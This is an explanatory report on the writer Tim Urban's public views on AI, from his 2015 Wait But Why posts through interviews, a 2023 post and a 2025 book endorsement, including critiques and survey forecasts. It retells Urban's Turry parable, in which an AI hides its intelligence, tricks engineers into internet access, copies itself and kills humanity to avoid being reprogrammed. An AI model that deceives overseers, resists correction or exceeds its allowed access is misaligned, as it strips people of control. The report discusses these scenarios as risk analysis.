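# Tim Urban's public comments on AI since 2022

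## What Urban argued about AI in 2015

Tim Urban is an American writer who co-founded the blog Wait But Why in 2013 and writes and illustrates its posts. They are very long, full of stick-figure drawings, and range from procrastination to the settlement of other planets. The site has more than 600,000 subscribers, according to the World Science Festival's short biography, *Tim Urban*. Urban is not an AI researcher, and he had thought of AI as science fiction before he took up the subject.

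In January 2015 Urban published two posts, "The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence" and "The AI Revolution: Our Immortality or Extinction". Urban (2015) explained in *The AI Revolution* that the first had taken him three weeks because he could not believe what he was reading and AI was "by far THE most important topic for our future". People who worked on AI risk welcomed the posts. On the website of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, Guan (2015) recommended them in *Wait But Why* as a "perfect primer for the layperson". Luke Muehlhauser (2015) guessed in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* that the posts were already among the most-read introductions to the topic since a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil nearly a decade earlier. Muehlhauser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very advanced AI safe.

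Urban's 2015 posts mostly summarised other people's views, especially those of Kurzweil and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Any comparison with his later statements therefore has to distinguish the views he reported from the ones he held.

### From faster progress to superintelligence

Urban opened the first post, which Gizmodo later republished, by imagining that he brought a man from 1750 to 2015, and supposed that the shock might kill him. To shock somebody else as badly, that man would have to go back to about 12,000 BC, before cities, because a visitor from 1500 would find 1750 strange but survivable. A person from 12,000 BC would in turn have to go back more than 100,000 years. Urban jokingly called each interval a Die Progress Unit, and the intervals get shorter over time. He explained this with Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which holds that more advanced societies advance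 faster because they are more advanced. If the pattern holds, the next interval might last only a couple of decades.

Urban thought people resist this because they extrapolate in straight lines and judge by the last few years. New technologies tend to follow an S-curve, with slow growth, then explosive growth (Phase 2), then a levelling off. He granted that 2008 to 2015 had been fairly flat, but added that "a new, huge Phase 2 growth spurt might be brewing right now".

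The historical premise is less certain than Urban suggested. Muehlhauser pointed out that scholars dispute whether progress sped up after 1985. It may have done so in information technology, but perhaps not in energy and transport. He also thought that most of the argument that followed did not depend on the answer, which seems right, since what a machine could become is a separate matter from how fast transport improved.

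Urban then divided AI into three levels. Artificial narrow intelligence does one thing, such as playing chess or filtering spam, and the worst he expected from it was an isolated disaster like a power cut or a market crash. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can perform any intellectual task that a person can. For artificial superintelligence (ASI), he borrowed Bostrom's definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom.

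Urban argued that getting from narrow systems to AGI takes computing power, which he thought would soon be cheap enough, and a way to make the machine smart. He admitted that "no one really knows" how to do the second, but described three possible routes. Engineers might copy the brain; his example was the artificial neural network, which learns by strengthening the connections that led to right answers. They might imitate evolution by breeding the programs that did best at a task. Or they might build a computer whose main job is to do AI research and rewrite its own code, which he thought could be the most promising method.

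In Urban's account, self-rewriting also drives the last step, from AGI to ASI. A program at roughly human level improves its own design, which makes it smarter and able to make bigger improvements more easily, until it far exceeds human intelligence. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and its result is an intelligence explosion, a 1965 term that Urban credited to I. J. Good. He saw no reason why a machine should stop at the human level, which is significant only to humans. Even a computer of exactly human intelligence would have large advantages, because its processors would run at ten million times the speed of neurons by his figures, and whatever one copy learned, all the others could have at once. In his most extreme illustration, which he said "could happen", a system with the understanding of a four-year-old produces a unified theory of physics within the hour and becomes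 an ASI 90 minutes after that.

### The staircase and the balance beam

Urban reused a drawing of a staircase to show how much it would matter if machines overtook people. In *Religion for the Nonreligious*, an earlier Wait But Why post about wisdom, the staircase ranked consciousness. An ant was low down, followed by a chicken, a monkey and a human, and above the human were more steps, which we can understand no better than a monkey understands us. In the second AI post on Wait But Why, the staircase ranks intelligence. A chimp can get used to the sight of a skyscraper but cannot grasp that humans built it. Running its brain thousands of times faster would not help, because it lacks the mental equipment. Urban asked readers to picture a machine only two steps above humans. Its lead over us would be as large as ours over the chimp, and it could not explain its work to us even if it tried.

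Urban used the staircase to argue that superintelligence means better thinking as well as faster thinking. He also used it to dramatise the intelligence explosion. A self-improving machine might need years to climb one step from the chimp's level, but only hours once it was two steps above us. Ten steps up, it might be jumping four steps every second. The staircase is weak evidence, because Urban placed the animals by rough guess, as he said in a footnote, and assumed the higher steps exist without showing that they do. He concluded from it that nobody can know what an ASI would do, but then spent much of the post predicting just that. The charitable reading is that he thought its methods were unknowable and its motives less so.

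Urban then argued that humans dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent animals on it, so an ASI would be the most powerful being in the history of life, with everyone else "entirely at its whim". A second drawing shows every species wobbling along a balance beam, from which 99.9 percent so far have fallen into permanent extinction. Bostrom's idea is that the beam has another side, where a species becomes permanently safe from extinction and its members need not die, but that nothing on Earth has yet been intelligent enough to fall that way. Urban wrote that Bostrom "really might be" right. If so, ASI is "likely to knock the human race off the beam", on one side or the other.

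The good side is less fanciful than it sounds if one accepts his premises. Urban argued that ageing is physical wear, as in a car, and that a machine that could rearrange atoms could repair the body indefinitely. Disease, hunger and climate change would be easier still to solve. His reading had led him to believe that humans might conquer death within his lifetime. The bad side is existential risk, the risk of permanent devastation to humanity, which in practice usually means extinction. Urban thought this was the only AI danger worth obsessing over, and he considered mass unemployment much less worrying.

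### The handwriting machine

The second Wait But Why post uses a short story to show how a harmless product could cause human extinction. Robotica, a company of 15 people, builds Turry, an AI with a mechanical arm that practises writing the note "We love our customers." Its goal is to write and test as many notes as possible, as quickly as possible, and to keep getting better at it. Turry gets better at the task, and then at improving itself. It eventually asks for a large library of casual English. The engineers are worried about competitors, so they break a company rule and connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later, every human on Earth dies within a day. Turry covers the planet with stacks of notes and sends probes to do the same elsewhere.

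Urban wrote the story to dispel the idea that a dangerous AI must be evil. Turry has no malice towards humans. Urban relied on Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, so Turry's goal would still be only to write the note, even after it became vastly smarter. But almost any goal creates subgoals. To keep writing, Turry has to avoid being dismantled or reprogrammed, and it needs atoms and energy. Humans are a threat because they could dismantle or reprogram it, and they are also a convenient supply of atoms.

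Urban also uses the plot to answer readers who would simply switch the AI off. Turry had become superintelligent well before the engineers suspected anything, and had hidden its intelligence. It chose its request because it predicted that they would give in. During its hour online, it copied itself elsewhere and tricked people into starting production of self-copying nanobots, which later all released poison gas at once.

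A kinder goal would not obviously help either. An ASI with the task of making people happy might put electrodes in their pleasure centres, and one with the task of ending hunger might kill everybody. Urban concluded that "almost any AI will default to Unfriendly AI", meaning AI that harms humanity, unless its makers design it with great care from the start. He thought that enough smart people with enough foresight might manage it, but he worried that companies and governments were racing to be first and that there was more money in new capabilities than in safety. The first ASI might need a lead of only a few days to suppress every later one, so there would be no second try. He thought catastrophe was "very likely" if the race ended before the science of safety was ready, but if the safety researchers finished first, "We'd be in very good hands."

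### The camps, and Urban's own place among them

Urban described four groups of experts with different views on when superintelligence would arrive. Kurzweil and others expected it within a few decades. Others, such as the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the psychologist Gary Marcus, thought this badly underestimated the difficulty. Bostrom thought nobody had grounds for certainty in either direction, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought superintelligence would probably never arrive.

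Urban then charted opinions by timing and outcome. He placed most of them in an area he labelled the Main Camp, and over three quarters of the experts in two neighbourhoods inside it, a figure based on his own reading rather than a survey. He put Kurzweil and others who were sure of a good ending on Confident Corner, and Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on Anxious Avenue. Anxious Avenue was near the middle of the chart because this second group found both the very good and the very bad outcome plausible and did not know which would come.

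That made the worried camp look less pessimistic than it was. Muehlhauser wrote that many of these people were 65 to 85 percent confident that machine superintelligence would lead to human extinction. He also knew one researcher who put the chance of a really good result at perhaps 65 percent.

Towards the end of the Wait But Why post, Urban confessed to "weird mixed feelings" and did not explicitly place himself in a camp. When he thought about the species, which might get only one chance, he wanted everyone to "take our time and be incredibly cautious about AI". But when he thought about not dying, and how galling it would be to die just before death was cured, he half-jokingly talked himself out of caution, reasoning that a lot of human art is bad anyway and that future people are not hoping for anything because they do not exist. He wrote that he had been "flip-flopping" like this for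 the last month.

A person alive in 2015 who might just miss immortality has a personal reason to want ASI soon, which conflicts with humanity's interest in getting it right. Urban did not resolve this conflict. His stated views come closest to Anxious Avenue. He was certain the subject was important, and he thought an extreme outcome likely, largely on Bostrom's authority, but he did not say how likely each extreme was.

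### Muehlhauser's corrections

Muehlhauser published his reply on 20 May 2015. He agreed with the posts in general and went through them passage by passage, admitting that some of his comments were nit-picky. (The human brain is not the most complex object in the known universe, he noted, since an African elephant's has three times as many neurons.)

Muehlhauser's last correction was, in his view, perhaps the most important. Urban had pictured developers giving an early system a crude goal, just to get it working, and planning to revise the goal for safety later. Muehlhauser suspected that a new goal would not be enough, because most early designs would be impossible to make robustly safe whatever goal they had. He compared the task to making Microsoft Windows unhackable in three years. No team could do it, because nobody designed Windows for that purpose; the only hope would be a different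 system that others had spent decades building for security from the ground up. The argument leads to a harsher version of Urban's conclusion, in which caution late in the race would help little and safety work would have to start long before AGI. It also supported MIRI's own research, and Muehlhauser closed with an invitation to apply for a job there. In 2017 he added a note that researchers disagree considerably about how hard the problem is.

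Muehlhauser also objected to Urban's claim that many thinkers expected a very quick passage from AGI to ASI. He agreed that many did, but they were a minority. In a survey Urban cited in his own second post, the median expert gave a two-year transition only a 10 percent chance. Besides, much knowledge comes from experiments that faster computers can't speed up. These objections seriously weaken the 90-minute scenario and Turry's surprise attack, which needs a fast takeoff. They don't weaken the balance beam argument, because a superintelligence that took twenty years to emerge could still lead to either extreme, though people would have longer to notice and respond.

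Finally, Urban claimed that many of the groups working on AI were trying to build systems that improve on their own. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue unless Urban meant ordinary machine learning. He said almost nobody was working on recursive self-improvement, which was too far beyond the abilities of the time, and he expected human engineers to do most of the work of reaching AGI. His objection affects how close the danger looked in 2015, but not what would follow if someone did build such a system.

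### Claims to compare with later statements

Four of Urban's claims from 2015 are definite enough to set beside what he has said since 2022.

- AI is the most important topic for humanity's future, and ASI would either solve the other problems people argue about or leave nobody around to have them.
- ASI would probably end in something like immortality or in extinction. He did not say which was likelier.
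- The coming decades would bring far more change than intuition suggests, and the step from AGI to ASI might be very short. He gave no date for AGI on his own authority and relied on surveys in which the median expert expected it by 2040.
- People should think and talk about AI and put more effort into it, and its builders should take however long safety requires. He proposed no law and no pause.

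## What he said about AI in interviews from 2022 to 2025

Urban began a book about politics in 2016 and published it in 2023. Much of what he said about AI in interviews around that time came up while he was discussing other subjects. His remarks are short, and he often talked about whichever side of the subject the host asked about. Three of the conversations took place in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and they provide a baseline for judging the later ones.

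### Three interviews before ChatGPT

Computer scientist Lex Fridman interviewed Urban on episode 264 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released on 13 February 2022. According to the episode's chapter list, they discussed AI for about seven minutes of more than two and a half hours. Fridman asked what concerned Urban about AI safety in the near future and the long term, and mentioned self-driving software, robots, recommendation systems and face recognition.

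Urban's answer was mainly about people. He thought humans were not very smart and were easy to manipulate through their emotions, which he saw happening in political polarisation. "There's a lot to be scared of for sure," he said, but he also described a future that excited him. He imagined sensors in the blood replacing the fitness band. An AI with data on his genome, arteries, calendar and goals would decide when he should eat, and a drone would drop the right meal through a slot in his wall. The AI would offer him coffee only for the next 15 minutes, based on when he had to get up. He thought most people would call this dystopian but would be wrong, because nobody would miss making bad small decisions and people could give that attention to their children or their work. He added that he had not studied the matter and was speculating.

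Extinction and superintelligence, the focus of his 2015 posts, do not come up in the AI chapter. This may be because Fridman's examples were all everyday systems, though he also asked about safety and the long term. When they discussed a disaster that kills everyone on Earth, Urban's example was a third world war, which a self-sufficient colony on Mars would survive. He was also excited about Neuralink, Elon Musk's company for connecting brains to computers. He called it a "maybe" but thought it might eventually change what a person is. He still wanted to live a very long time, a wish that had conflicted with his caution in 2015, and said fifty centuries sounded about right.

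The AI chapter ends with an early version of the argument Urban would make in 2023. Fridman said free speech mattered because people had to be able to speak up when companies misused data. The other speaker replied that "we need to have our wits about us as a society", and that free speech is how the "big brain" thinks. The transcript does not name the speakers, but this is almost certainly Urban, who used both phrases in other interviews.

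He explained the big brain on 31 March 2022 on *Stay Tuned*, former federal prosecutor Preet Bharara's podcast for CAFE. When people in a group say what they think, their minds work together like neurons. If 99 of them believe something false and one can disprove it, the 99 can drop it. If they are afraid to speak, each assumes that everyone else agrees with the accepted opinion, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, and the group becomes stupider than its members.

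Bharara also asked Urban how he learned a subject, and Urban used AI as his example. He said he tries to get from about three to five or six, where learning is quickest, on a scale where ten is a world expert. For the 2015 posts, that meant roughly four books, 50 or 60 articles and some conversations. He thought his timing was lucky because many people had begun to hear about AI but hardly any knew the difference between narrow and general intelligence. He said he was not advising experts or creating new knowledge, and that nobody would rely on him for anything to do with AI. He claimed less authority here than the tone of the posts suggests, and his later remarks on AI are also best read as those of a non-expert.

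In a bonus segment for subscribers, Urban told Bharara why he thought AI was "a more existential issue than climate change", according to CAFE's notes. This is the clearest sign from before ChatGPT that he still put AI near the top of humanity's problems, as he had in 2015. The comparison was uneven, though, because he had said in the main interview that he had so far avoided the subject of climate change and would not take it on without reading a great many books.

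The last of the three was *Are Humans Headed Toward a Utopian or Dystopian Future?* (2022), an episode of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, dated 5 October. Diamandis is an entrepreneur who is consistently optimistic about technology. According to RDCO's summary of the episode, Urban said that by 2060 things would be either "mind-blowingly awesome" or "really awful", with little in between, and gently pushed back when Diamandis leaned towards the first. This repeats Urban's balance beam metaphor and adds a year, though here he was talking about technology in general. The summary gives no odds for either outcome.

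### The stakes go up in both directions

Urban's book, *What's Our Problem? A Self-Help Book for Societies*, came out in February 2023. On episode 360 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released the day before, he said the book began in mid-2016, when he was reading about future inventions and worried that people would mess them up. Technology kept growing, but society seemed to him to be getting less wise. He set out to explain why in a post of about a thousand words, which became the book over six years.

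Urban's view of the pace of change had hardly shifted. The book presents human history as a volume of 1,000 pages, each covering 250 years. Hunter-gatherers fill the first 950, and recorded history starts on page 976. The time traveller he had written about in 2015 also returned, in a milder version that gave people more credit for getting used to things. A visitor from the 1700s falls to his knees in a supermarket, weeping with joy, but soon complains that the oranges are out of stock.

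He also admitted to one bad forecast, about virtual reality. Around 2015 he tried Facebook's headsets and felt what he had felt as a child when he first made a figure move on a screen. He planned a long post saying the technology would change everything, but politics got in the way. "I would have been wrong in the post," he told Fridman, and he still could not explain why the revolution had not happened. His confidence about AI rests partly on the same instinct, that a technology that feels like a turning point probably is one.

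The book's central claim about technology is that more of it makes good times better and bad times worse. His evidence was the twentieth century, which was the best so far for wealth, health and life expectancy but also had the biggest wars, the biggest genocide and the first nuclear weapons. He argued that if both the good and the bad keep growing, the good eventually stops mattering, because a bad enough event would end civilisation. He also argued that destroying is easier than building, borrowing a thought experiment from Bostrom in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb by microwaving sand. Civilisation would then probably be back in the Stone Age, since a tiny fraction of people would do it.

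Urban thought the bad side would not necessarily win, because the good might become so good that it protects everyone. As an example, he cited Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AIs run everything. Murder is only a nuisance there, because the victim has a backup and gets a new body. The murderer is followed by a small drone forever. Urban thought something like this could be part of our future, perhaps within a lifetime, but he did not know how it would come about. He called himself an optimist and said in the same answer that "the dumbest thing we can do is not be scared."

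Fridman then asked what share of possible futures led to the very good outcome. Urban would not give a number and talked instead about Rome and how hard it is to see the shape of a coastline while running along the beach. He said that something that changes everything might be on its way, and that there were a few candidates. He did not name them, although ChatGPT had been out for more than two months.

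At the end of their three-hour conversation, Fridman asked whether humans would still be around in 250 years or whether AI would have taken over completely. Urban had just said that by then medicine would let people live until they chose to stop. "The optimist in me", he said, "and maybe the stupid kind of 2023 person in me", believed that we would figure it out. He then quoted a friend who invests in new technology and whose only prediction is that the future will be weird, and he warned against projecting the last few decades forward, as he had in 2015. His answer to the takeover question was lighter in tone than his earlier comments, but it was a parting remark, and he undercut it as he made it.

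He also said that after reading three things about some new AI, he was tempted to give a talk on it, but had to stop himself because he would only be repeating the last person he had read. This may explain why he said so little about AI that year.

### A flashlight in the fog

The book's remedy is better discussion. Urban asks readers to imagine two characters in every head. The primitive mind is old survival software that wants certainty and agreement with the tribe. The higher mind wants the truth and does not mind being wrong. A person's thinking, like a whole society's, moves up and down a ladder depending on which mind is in control. He told Fridman that wisdom means doing what people a hundred years from now would do if they could come back with their hindsight. Nobody has that hindsight, but open argument is like a flashlight in fog that lets people see four feet ahead instead of one.

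He avoided saying where the path led. In his view, communists had gone wrong by being certain about how to reach utopia, and he wanted only to improve the chances of finding the way. This modesty is also a weakness, because it leaves the book's argument without a specific proposal about AI. At this point he also treated AI as a calm subject. He said that if someone told him something about AI, he would probably think with his higher mind, because his identity was not tied up with it. By his own theory, that advantage lasts only until people start to treat their opinions on AI as signs of group membership.

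In Clearer Thinking's *What's wrong with society, and how can we fix it?* (2023), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg published on 3 August, Urban said that as someone who writes about AI, he could not avoid "a lot of fear about how bad it could get", even though he loved to imagine how good 2050 might be. He compared humanity to an organism that somebody keeps handing more powerful weapons while it gets no smarter, and said this could be "the recipe for utter disaster". He suggested it might even be the Great Filter, the hypothetical barrier that stops most civilisations from lasting, then added, "Or maybe not." When Greenberg mentioned the debate about whether technology has slowed down since the 1970s, Urban cited the refrigerator, the microwave, television and the internet, and said that grandparents and grandchildren had never before lived in such different worlds. That is true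 over two centuries, as Greenberg had said, but it does not settle whether technology has slowed down in the last fifty years.

Urban expresses his fear more plainly here than in either conversation with Fridman. Six months had passed, but Greenberg had also asked a different question, why Urban wrote the book, and his reason was the danger of new technology.

Urban told Greenberg that most of the criticism he received was from readers who thought he had chosen the wrong target by spending so many pages on left-wing intolerance when the country faced fascism, nuclear weapons and AI. He replied that the decay of liberal habits was "the foundational threat underneath all the other threats". He compares liberal society to a house, and angry movements on the left and the right to wrecking balls. He argues that people will lose the ability to think together if the house falls, and will then mishandle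 all the bigger dangers. If it stands, he said, "we will be making better decisions about AI and better decisions about nuclear".

### Would better discussion make AI safe?

In Urban's story of Turry, the handwriting machine, public argument could have influenced its makers' decision to connect it to the internet. Voters who understood the danger might have demanded an enforceable rule for every company, so no firm would have lost by obeying it. Public discussion also affects how much money goes into safety research and whether engineers with doubts dare to speak up.

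But Turry was dangerous before anyone broke a rule. Even excellent public debate would not have revealed its hidden intelligence or told the engineers how to build a machine with safer aims. Luke Muehlhauser's criticism of the 2015 posts makes the problem harder. If most early designs cannot be made safe afterwards, even a wise society may have to spend decades looking for an answer. It could decide to fund the search and wait, but it would still have to find the answer.

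Urban could fairly reply that research is discussion too. The scientist at the top of his ladder is glad when somebody finds a flaw in his idea, and a field in which people freely attack each other's safety claims will catch more mistakes than one in which they defer to their employers. That helps the technical work, but it works best when people can be wrong and try again. An idea that loses an argument does no lasting harm, whereas Urban wrote in 2015 that the first superintelligence might leave no second try. He also argued then that nobody could know what such a machine would do, in which case four feet of visibility may not be enough.

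The microwaved bomb is also an awkward example for him. A healthier public debate among everyone else will not dissuade the few people who want to destroy everything. The majority can agree to restrict the dangerous tool, but that is again a choice about technology. The danger also differs from the one in the Turry story. In 2015 Urban mainly feared a machine that does exactly what decent people told it to, while the 2023 example is about bad people with a powerful weapon. This is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because a book on politics naturally leads to human misuse. Yet the happy ending he described to Fridman, in which benevolent AIs keep everyone safe, assumes that somebody has already solved the problem from 2015, which he had stopped talking about.

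Even for human choices, the flashlight argument depends on the public being able to influence the people who decide. Urban told Fridman that a small number of people were pulling some big levers, and that three people at Facebook could come out of a meeting having changed the world. He added that such people also follow the crowd, which would give public opinion some influence over them. The argument doesn't establish how much influence it has over an AI company in a race.

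Urban told Greenberg he hoped that people would find a little courage, the madness would die down as McCarthyism had, and society could "maybe then" deal with its existential risks better. He was scared of those risks but said, "I don't feel hopeless," and he thought the mood could turn quickly. But repairing society before dealing with AI may not leave enough time, since he had warned in 2015 that the last step to superintelligence might take hours. A slower arrival would give his plan more time. McCarthyism is also an ambiguous precedent, because it coincided with the early nuclear arms race. The country got through both, which suggests that a society in a bad state can survive a dangerous technology, whether by judgement or by luck.

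The book's argument is strongest as a claim about governing AI, where fear and tribal loyalty can make decisions worse, but it does not replace the technical half of what he wrote in 2015.

### Other conversations

Other hosts were interested in different parts of the book. The introduction to Mounk's *Tim Urban on Everything* lists productive habits, the troubles of American society and "chronocentrism", the belief that one's own time is specially important. The reading list for Jordan Harbinger's *What's Our Problem and How Do We Solve It* mostly covers media, bias and free speech. In 2025 Urban talked with the philosopher Peter Boghossian and the writer Coleman Hughes, and the show notes for both conversations list AI as a topic. The notes suggest that he was still discussing it, but they don't indicate whether he had become more hopeful or more afraid.

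## What he wrote on X, and his advice of May 2023

In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out, Urban posted advice on X, then called Twitter. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it late that month in *AI #13* (2023), an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, along with an objection from another user, Mike Young, and Urban's reply.

Urban wrote that optimists and pessimists alike faced "existential risk at worst and a vastly different future world at best". The familiar world might well be gone before long, he said, so people should enjoy it while they could. He told them to travel to the places on their list, try the hobby they had been putting off, spend time with the people they loved, and savour sunny Saturdays and good meals. If they later felt nostalgic for these days, they would at least know they had used them well.

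The post, as Mowshowitz quoted it, does not mention AI. But Young took it to be about AI, and Urban answered him on that basis. Mowshowitz filed it under the heading "People Are Worried About AI Killing Us".

### The claim and the advice

Urban stated the first part of the post as fact. It resembles the balance beam he described in 2015, but the good outcome is vaguer. It was immortality then, and now it is only a very different world, which people might love or hate.

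He gave no probability and no date. "That much longer" could mean five years or thirty, and someone who put the chance of extinction at 2 percent could have written the same post as someone who put it at 60 percent. This is presumably why Mowshowitz described Urban as "an unknown amount of worried". Other people in the same part of the newsletter had clearer positions. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thought that AI would probably kill everyone. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had written an essay on how an AI might go rogue, and the former Israeli prime minister Naftali Bennett wanted countries to create an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

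Byrnes also complained that people confuse disagreement about how dangerous AI is with disagreement about what to do. The same distinction applies to Urban's post, which moves from the danger to the advice with the word "so". A reader could accept that the familiar world is ending and still think travel is a poor response, or could expect AI to change very little and take the advice anyway.

The reason Urban gave for the advice also covers only part of his claim. Only survivors can feel nostalgic, so he was thinking of people who live on in a changed world and miss the old one. Someone who expects extinction could follow the advice for a simpler reason, because they may not be alive to enjoy anything later.

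Young found the post "weirdly dark". He thought Urban had overlooked the possibility that AI would make life vastly better, in which case people might look back on the present as terrible. Urban replied "Definitely" and asked why people shouldn't play it safe. At worst, he said, they would make the most of their time and then discover they had more of it than they thought.

Urban conceded Young's point about the future and defended only the advice. This makes the post harder to read as a turn to pessimism. It also allows for a future that his original claim had left out, in which the familiar world continues.

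But Young's point also affects the advice, because if a much better future is coming, a person has a strong reason to reach it alive and in good health. Urban himself was drawn to this argument in 2015. For someone who takes that possibility seriously, playing it safe might mean giving up smoking and skipping the motorcycle tour.

### When the advice has a cost

Urban's reply to Young is right for most of the things Urban recommended, because people give up almost nothing by doing them. An evening with one's parents, for example, is worth having whatever AI does next, and they are getting older in any case.

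Travel can be different. Suppose a woman of 40 has $20,000 in savings and can spend it on a long trip now or keep it for ten years. The trip is worth 10 points to her in any future. If the future is much like the present, the savings are worth 15, because they could support her through illness or unemployment. In a much better future they are worth only 2, because most things she needs have become cheap. After a catastrophe they are worth nothing. With these invented numbers, the better choice depends on how likely each future is.

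| What the future is like | Spend the savings now | Keep them |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 15 |
| Much better | 10 | 2 |
| Catastrophic | 10 | 0 |

If she is 90 percent sure of a familiar future and divides the remaining 10 percent equally between the other two, keeping the money is worth 13.6 points on average, which is more than the trip. If she thinks a familiar future is only 50 percent likely, keeping the money is worth 8 points and she should go. The two choices are equal at about 64 percent.

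The expensive part of Urban's advice therefore depends on a probability he did not give. His reply also understates the worst case. If the world stays familiar, the woman has had her trip, but she is five points worse off than if she had saved, and she may find this out when she is ill or unemployed.

Saving could also make sense in a much better future, because the money might buy early access to a treatment that adds decades of healthy life. Savings would then be worth 30 points instead of 2. If she thinks this future is as likely as a catastrophe, keeping the money averages 15 points, however unlikely the familiar future is. She should then save even if she is certain the world is about to change beyond recognition.

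She could also put off the decision. She can still spend the money next year, when the outlook is clearer, but she can't get it back after the trip. Waiting makes sense if AI changes the world gradually and people can see it coming. It makes much less sense if the change is as sudden as in Urban's story of Turry, where nobody had any warning.

### Working for a good outcome

Mowshowitz thought there was a very strong argument for doing worthwhile things if the alternative was simply not doing them. But he pointed out that the alternative is usually to invest in the future, and asked, "Which future?" Plans for a normal life are less likely to work out if the world is likely to change a great deal, so he thought people should put less into them and enjoy more now. Up to this point, he was giving Urban a better argument than Urban's own.

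He also suggested using the time to fight for a good outcome. He highly recommended this to anyone who could find a way that might make a difference, even if the effort would very probably achieve nothing. This follows from the size of the stakes, since a small chance of helping to prevent extinction can be worth more than a near certainty of a slightly better pension.

Urban told Young to play it safe, which normally means making an accident less likely. Tetraspace, another user whom Mowshowitz quoted, discussed the rule that one should treat a gun as loaded unless one is sure it isn't, because some things are bad enough to justify precautions even when they may not happen. Urban's precaution protects people from regret but does nothing to reduce the danger from AI.

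He had asked more of people in his earlier work. In 2015 he wanted them to put more effort into AI, and in his book, published three months before the post, he asked them to repair public debate. A few sentences on social media don't show that he had given up on either goal. Most of his readers had no obvious way to influence an AI company, and for them his advice was reasonable enough.

Mowshowitz thought people could enjoy life and still have an impact on the future, calling enjoyment "mostly not a rival good". In his view, a responsible amount of it helps people do their work, and going beyond that does not make them better off for long.

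This is convincing about rest, since people who never take a Saturday off tend to burn out, but less convincing about large sums of money or whole years. If the woman with $20,000 spends it on the trip, she cannot use it to retrain for a job in AI safety or give it to people who already have one. The word "responsible" also makes the claim hard to test. If it means enjoyment that does not interfere with the work, the claim is true by definition.

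### A book endorsement in 2025

Two years later Urban made a more urgent written statement, in an endorsement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everybody. The book is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Urban had written about in 2015, and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI. Soares (2025) included Urban's praise in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, his announcement on 14 May, four months before the book went on sale.

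Urban wrote that the book "may prove to be the most important book of our time". By his account, it argues that humanity is far from ready to make superintelligence safely and is therefore on a fast track to extinction. He praised its parables and clear explanations, and called it an urgent plea for people to save themselves while they still can.

In this endorsement, Urban reported Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of extinction without saying whether he shared it, much as he had mostly reported other people's views in 2015. Some of the other endorsers quoted on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were more explicit about their own views. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on national security, found the case for near-certain annihilation compelling. The retired general Jack Shanahan was sceptical that the current path would lead to extinction but still thought the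 proposals deserved serious attention, so praise for the book does not prove agreement with it.

Even so, Urban is unlikely to have thought the book's main argument was foolish, since he called the book potentially the most important of our time. He also presented Yudkowsky as expecting extinction on the current path, which is more accurate than his 2015 chart, where he placed Yudkowsky near the middle.

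MIRI was surer than Mowshowitz had been about what Urban thought. Its later post, *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), included him among supporters who were "already on the record as seriously worried" about AI smarter than humans, and said they had been fighting the good fight for years, if not decades. His interviews with Preet Bharara for CAFE and with Spencer Greenberg give this some support. But "seriously worried" covers a wide range of probabilities, and MIRI wrote the post to promote the book.

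Readers of MIRI's post argued about how much an endorsement reveals. One commenter called the endorsements filtered evidence, because a publicity campaign can approach many people and print only the favourable replies. Others answered that public support for a book with such a blunt title was hard to get. MIRI reported that many members of Congress, government officials and their staff had declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. Urban had less to lose than they did, since he had been writing about extinction from AI under his own name for ten years.

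In his May 2023 post, Urban had told people to enjoy the world while it lasted. In his endorsement, he instead recommended a plea for them to save themselves, and helped to spread it. Soares hoped that well-known supporters would make it easier for others to voice their alarm without fear of sounding alarmist. Mowshowitz had suggested something similar two years earlier. The endorsement was only a few sentences long, so it need not have taken much of Urban's time away from enjoying life.

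## How the forecasts he reported in 2015 have fared

Urban's second AI post, which Wait But Why published on 27 January 2015, gave several dates for AGI and superintelligence, most of which he took from other people. The most prominent came from a survey of experts that Müller and Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013 and described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of roughly human-level AI, assuming science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

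Urban also cited a smaller survey by the author James Barrat, who asked people at an AGI conference when they thought AGI would arrive. Of those surveyed, 42 percent said by 2030, 25 percent by 2050, 20 percent by 2100, 10 percent after 2100 and 2 percent never. Urban also reported Ray Kurzweil's predictions of AGI by 2029 and a world transformed by superintelligence by 2045.

### Who answered, and what they were asked

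Urban wrote that the larger survey had asked "hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences". Of the 549 people asked, 170 replied, and only two of the four groups surveyed were conference audiences.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Two conferences on AGI, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
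| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

Participants in the AGI conferences, the group most committed to general AI as a research goal, sent 42 percent of the replies. Without them, the headline year would have been later. Muehlhauser thought Urban should have used the most-cited authors' estimate of 2050 instead, though he called the difference small. That estimate also has a weakness, because 71 of the 100 authors did not reply.

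Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They avoided the term AGI because they thought it would tie the survey to one camp. Urban relabelled high-level machine intelligence as AGI, but a machine could meet the survey's definition and still fail his, because there might still be some professions it couldn't carry out.

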